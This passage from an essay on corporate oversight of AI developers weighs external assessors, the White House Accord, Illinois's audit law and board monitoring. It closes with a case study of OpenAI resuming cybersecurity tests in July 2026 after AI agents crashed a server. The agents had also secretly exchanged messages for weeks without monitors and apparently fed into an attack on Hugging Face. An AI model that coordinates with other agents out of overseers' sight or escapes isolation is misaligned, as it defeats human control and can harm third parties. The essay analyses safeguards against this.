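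Zvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An internal auditor could check this, or the committee could require it in the next assessment contract. The committee could also choose the assessors and set their scope itself, so that they would depend on the directors for future work.

Assessors should also work between launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined several developers as companies, and METR can repeat the assessment at intervals regardless of what they are releasing. METR gave each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. A committee that received such a report every few months would learn about testing and internal use as well as new products.

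### The White House Accord and Illinois's audit law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. ITPro quotes the company as saying that in the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

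The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might still face a lawsuit over misleading statements. California's allegations against OpenAI include misleading statements.

The promised board committee would change little at OpenAI, which already has one. It would also do little to restrain Zuckerberg or Musk, who can replace any director on it. An outside auditor free to publish findings could matter more at their companies, because the auditor's position would not depend on the controlling shareholder.

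Illinois's audit law for AI developers makes an outside check a legal duty, so a company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But directors still depend on management if management chooses the auditor, decides which records the auditor sees and summarises the report for them. A board can avoid this by having its safety committee hire the auditor and receive the report directly.

### Does closer monitoring make executives share less?

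The main objection to all these arrangements is that executives who are monitored will tell their directors less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, so the directors will know less than before.

Whether a strict board ends up better informed than a friendly one depends on how much it can learn without the chief executive. Suppose he would pass on 60 per cent of serious warnings to a friendly board and 30 per cent to a strict one. If the strict board has its own sources, which independently catch half of all warnings, it will hear 65 per cent of them, slightly more than the friendly board. If its sources catch only 40 per cent, it will hear 58 per cent, slightly less. The break-even point is about 43 per cent, so a board that makes only a token effort at monitoring could learn less than one that makes none.

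If someone working for the directors can read the original test records, incident logs and records of staff disagreements, the directors lose little when the chief executive won't discuss them. They still need his cooperation to learn about his plans, or about a rival's launch date that he heard in a private conversation. Staff may also write less down once they know that outsiders can read it.

The reply has a weakness in practice, because embedded assessors still need management's consent to obtain information. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Reuters has reported that companies fear evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, but the committee could judge that risk as well as management can. If executives had to agree to access only once, when they signed the contract, they could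 not reduce it later in response to what the assessors were finding.

### The restart of 7 July 2026

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, three days after agents had crashed a server and a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. That decision is a good case for comparing these arrangements. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general concern this type of decision, such as how quickly to resume testing the same models after a partial fix.

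A reporting line would probably not have helped, because the people who knew about the crash were apparently not alarmed by it. Committee staff would have had only one working day to notice the incident and reach Kolter, because the crash happened on a Saturday that was also a national holiday and the tests resumed the following Tuesday.

An internal auditor could have found in the spring that OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. The auditor would only have needed to compare a list of tests with a list of monitored systems, without understanding anything about the agents. If staff had then turned the monitors on, the company would have had a much better chance of understanding the agents' messages in May.

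Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators with an employee's access might have caught it. But METR's assessment under the November agreement covers a training run, and Transluce's covers alignment tests, so neither team would necessarily have examined a cybersecurity test.

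A rule requiring staff to justify a restart would have had the best chance. After an unexplained failure, tests would have stayed off until staff showed what had happened and that the agents were still isolated. Staff could not honestly have shown that the agents were isolated, because the agents had been exchanging messages for weeks. To explain the crash properly, staff would have needed to examine the agents' message board before erasing it. The directors could have approved the rule months before, so none of them would have had to act over the holiday weekend.

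The rule would have to require evidence of isolation, such as network records. A plausible explanation is easy to give, and one had already satisfied the responders on 27 June. A week's delay from 7 July would have kept the tests off during the weekend of the attack, but the same weakness could have led to a later attack unless someone had used the week to find it.
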